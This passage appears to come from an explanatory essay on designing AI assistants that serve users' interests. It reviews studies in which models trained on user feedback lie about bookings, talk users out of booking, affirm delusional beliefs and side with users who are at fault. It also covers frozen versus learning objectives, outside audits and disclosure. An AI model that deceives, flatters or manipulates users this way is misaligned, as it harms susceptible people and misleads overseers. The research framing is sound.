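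Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the harmful behaviour, and attempts to fix it often worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on those tests but did little to reduce the behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. No real users took part in these experiments. *Position* mentions reports of real conversations in which an assistant kept affirming increasingly delusional beliefs, but these individual cases don't show that training on ratings was the cause.

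*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model can't tell which users want validation. The researchers trained a model on the reactions of simulated users, varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted on who was at fault. For every 10 points added to that share, the model sided with people who were at fault 3 to 4 points more often. It could still tell who was at fault, but it sided more readily with everyone. The increase was 11 points for people who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 for people who made no request, so asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. When the researchers stated users' goals during training, the model mostly sided more with the users who wanted validation, rather than with everyone.

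These results suggest that what an agent knows about its users affects who is harmed. An evening assistant with years of someone's history is more likely to single out susceptible users, while a chatbot that knows little about its users may get worse for all of them. Averages can hide harm to susceptible users, so the designer should check them separately. Zhang and colleagues also want developers to report the mix of users that a model learned from.

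User feedback isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it after each training stage in three families of open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. So a designer who freezes the objective still has to test for sycophancy. But these models learned from fixed preference data, so the results are weak evidence about an agent that keeps learning from the people it serves.

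### Freezing the objective or letting it learn

Benthall and Shekman advise against online reward learning, in which the reward function keeps training on data from the system's own operation. They warn that principals may misreport what they want and that the system can manipulate the data it learns from. Freezing the objective prevents either from changing it after deployment, and an auditor can be sure that the objective they tested is the one in use.

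The case for continued learning is that people's lives change and someone has to add whatever the objective left out. Occasional retraining is safer than constant learning, but Carroll and colleagues warn that it may not undo a lock-in, because someone the agent has already changed may ask for more of the same.

A designer can get much of the benefit of both quick updates and a stable objective by separating facts from values. The assistant can learn at once that the viewer's alarm has moved to nine or that she has finished a series, and it can obey a new setting as soon as she changes it. The weight it gives to her sleep relative to her pleasure should stay fixed between releases. The designer would re-estimate that weight a few times a year, partly from people whose assistant hasn't been learning from them, and put each new version through the same tests as the first. An assistant that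 misjudges her in January may therefore go on doing so until April unless she corrects it herself, but that delay is acceptable for an agent that chooses television programmes. The separation isn't perfect, because which series she finishes depends partly on what the assistant has offered her.

### Who checks, and how people can object

A company that profits from longer viewing shouldn't be the only judge of whether its assistant is good for people. An outside auditor can apply the fiduciary rubric, but only with enough access. Williams and colleagues point out that only someone with the training data can run their most informative check, which is to read the model's answers to prompts like those it trained on. An auditor with only the finished product could run the standard tests and find little wrong. Auditors should therefore be able to see the objective, samples of the training prompts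 and the trial results for each group of users.

Consumer Reports' *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* argues that checks should cover the organisation that runs an agent as well as the software, because the organisation is part of the system. Its proposed guarantees start with the organisation's governance rules and how it handles people's data. An auditor of the evening assistant would want to know who can change the weight on sleep, and whether that person's bonus depends on viewing time.

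Disclosure lets the people affected do some of the checking. Benthall and Shekman explain that a fiduciary's duty to reveal relevant facts, especially conflicts of interest, gives the principal a chance to contest a decision. They suggest that an AI might also disclose when its objective doesn't cover the situation and ask for more information. The assistant could tell the viewer, "On work nights I suggest one episode, because you were usually less happy the next morning after two." She would then know what it inferred, from what evidence and with what effect, which she couldn't learn from thousands of published neural-network weights.

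She should then be able to correct the inference, delete the evidence behind it or switch off its effect. Her correction can be wrong about what is good for her, as the studies of people's stated reasons showed. The assistant can still obey the correction tonight, since she has authority over her own evening even when she is mistaken, and keep it as evidence for the next release. If she says a new baby made her unhappy on those mornings, the designer also learns of a confounder that was missing from the log.
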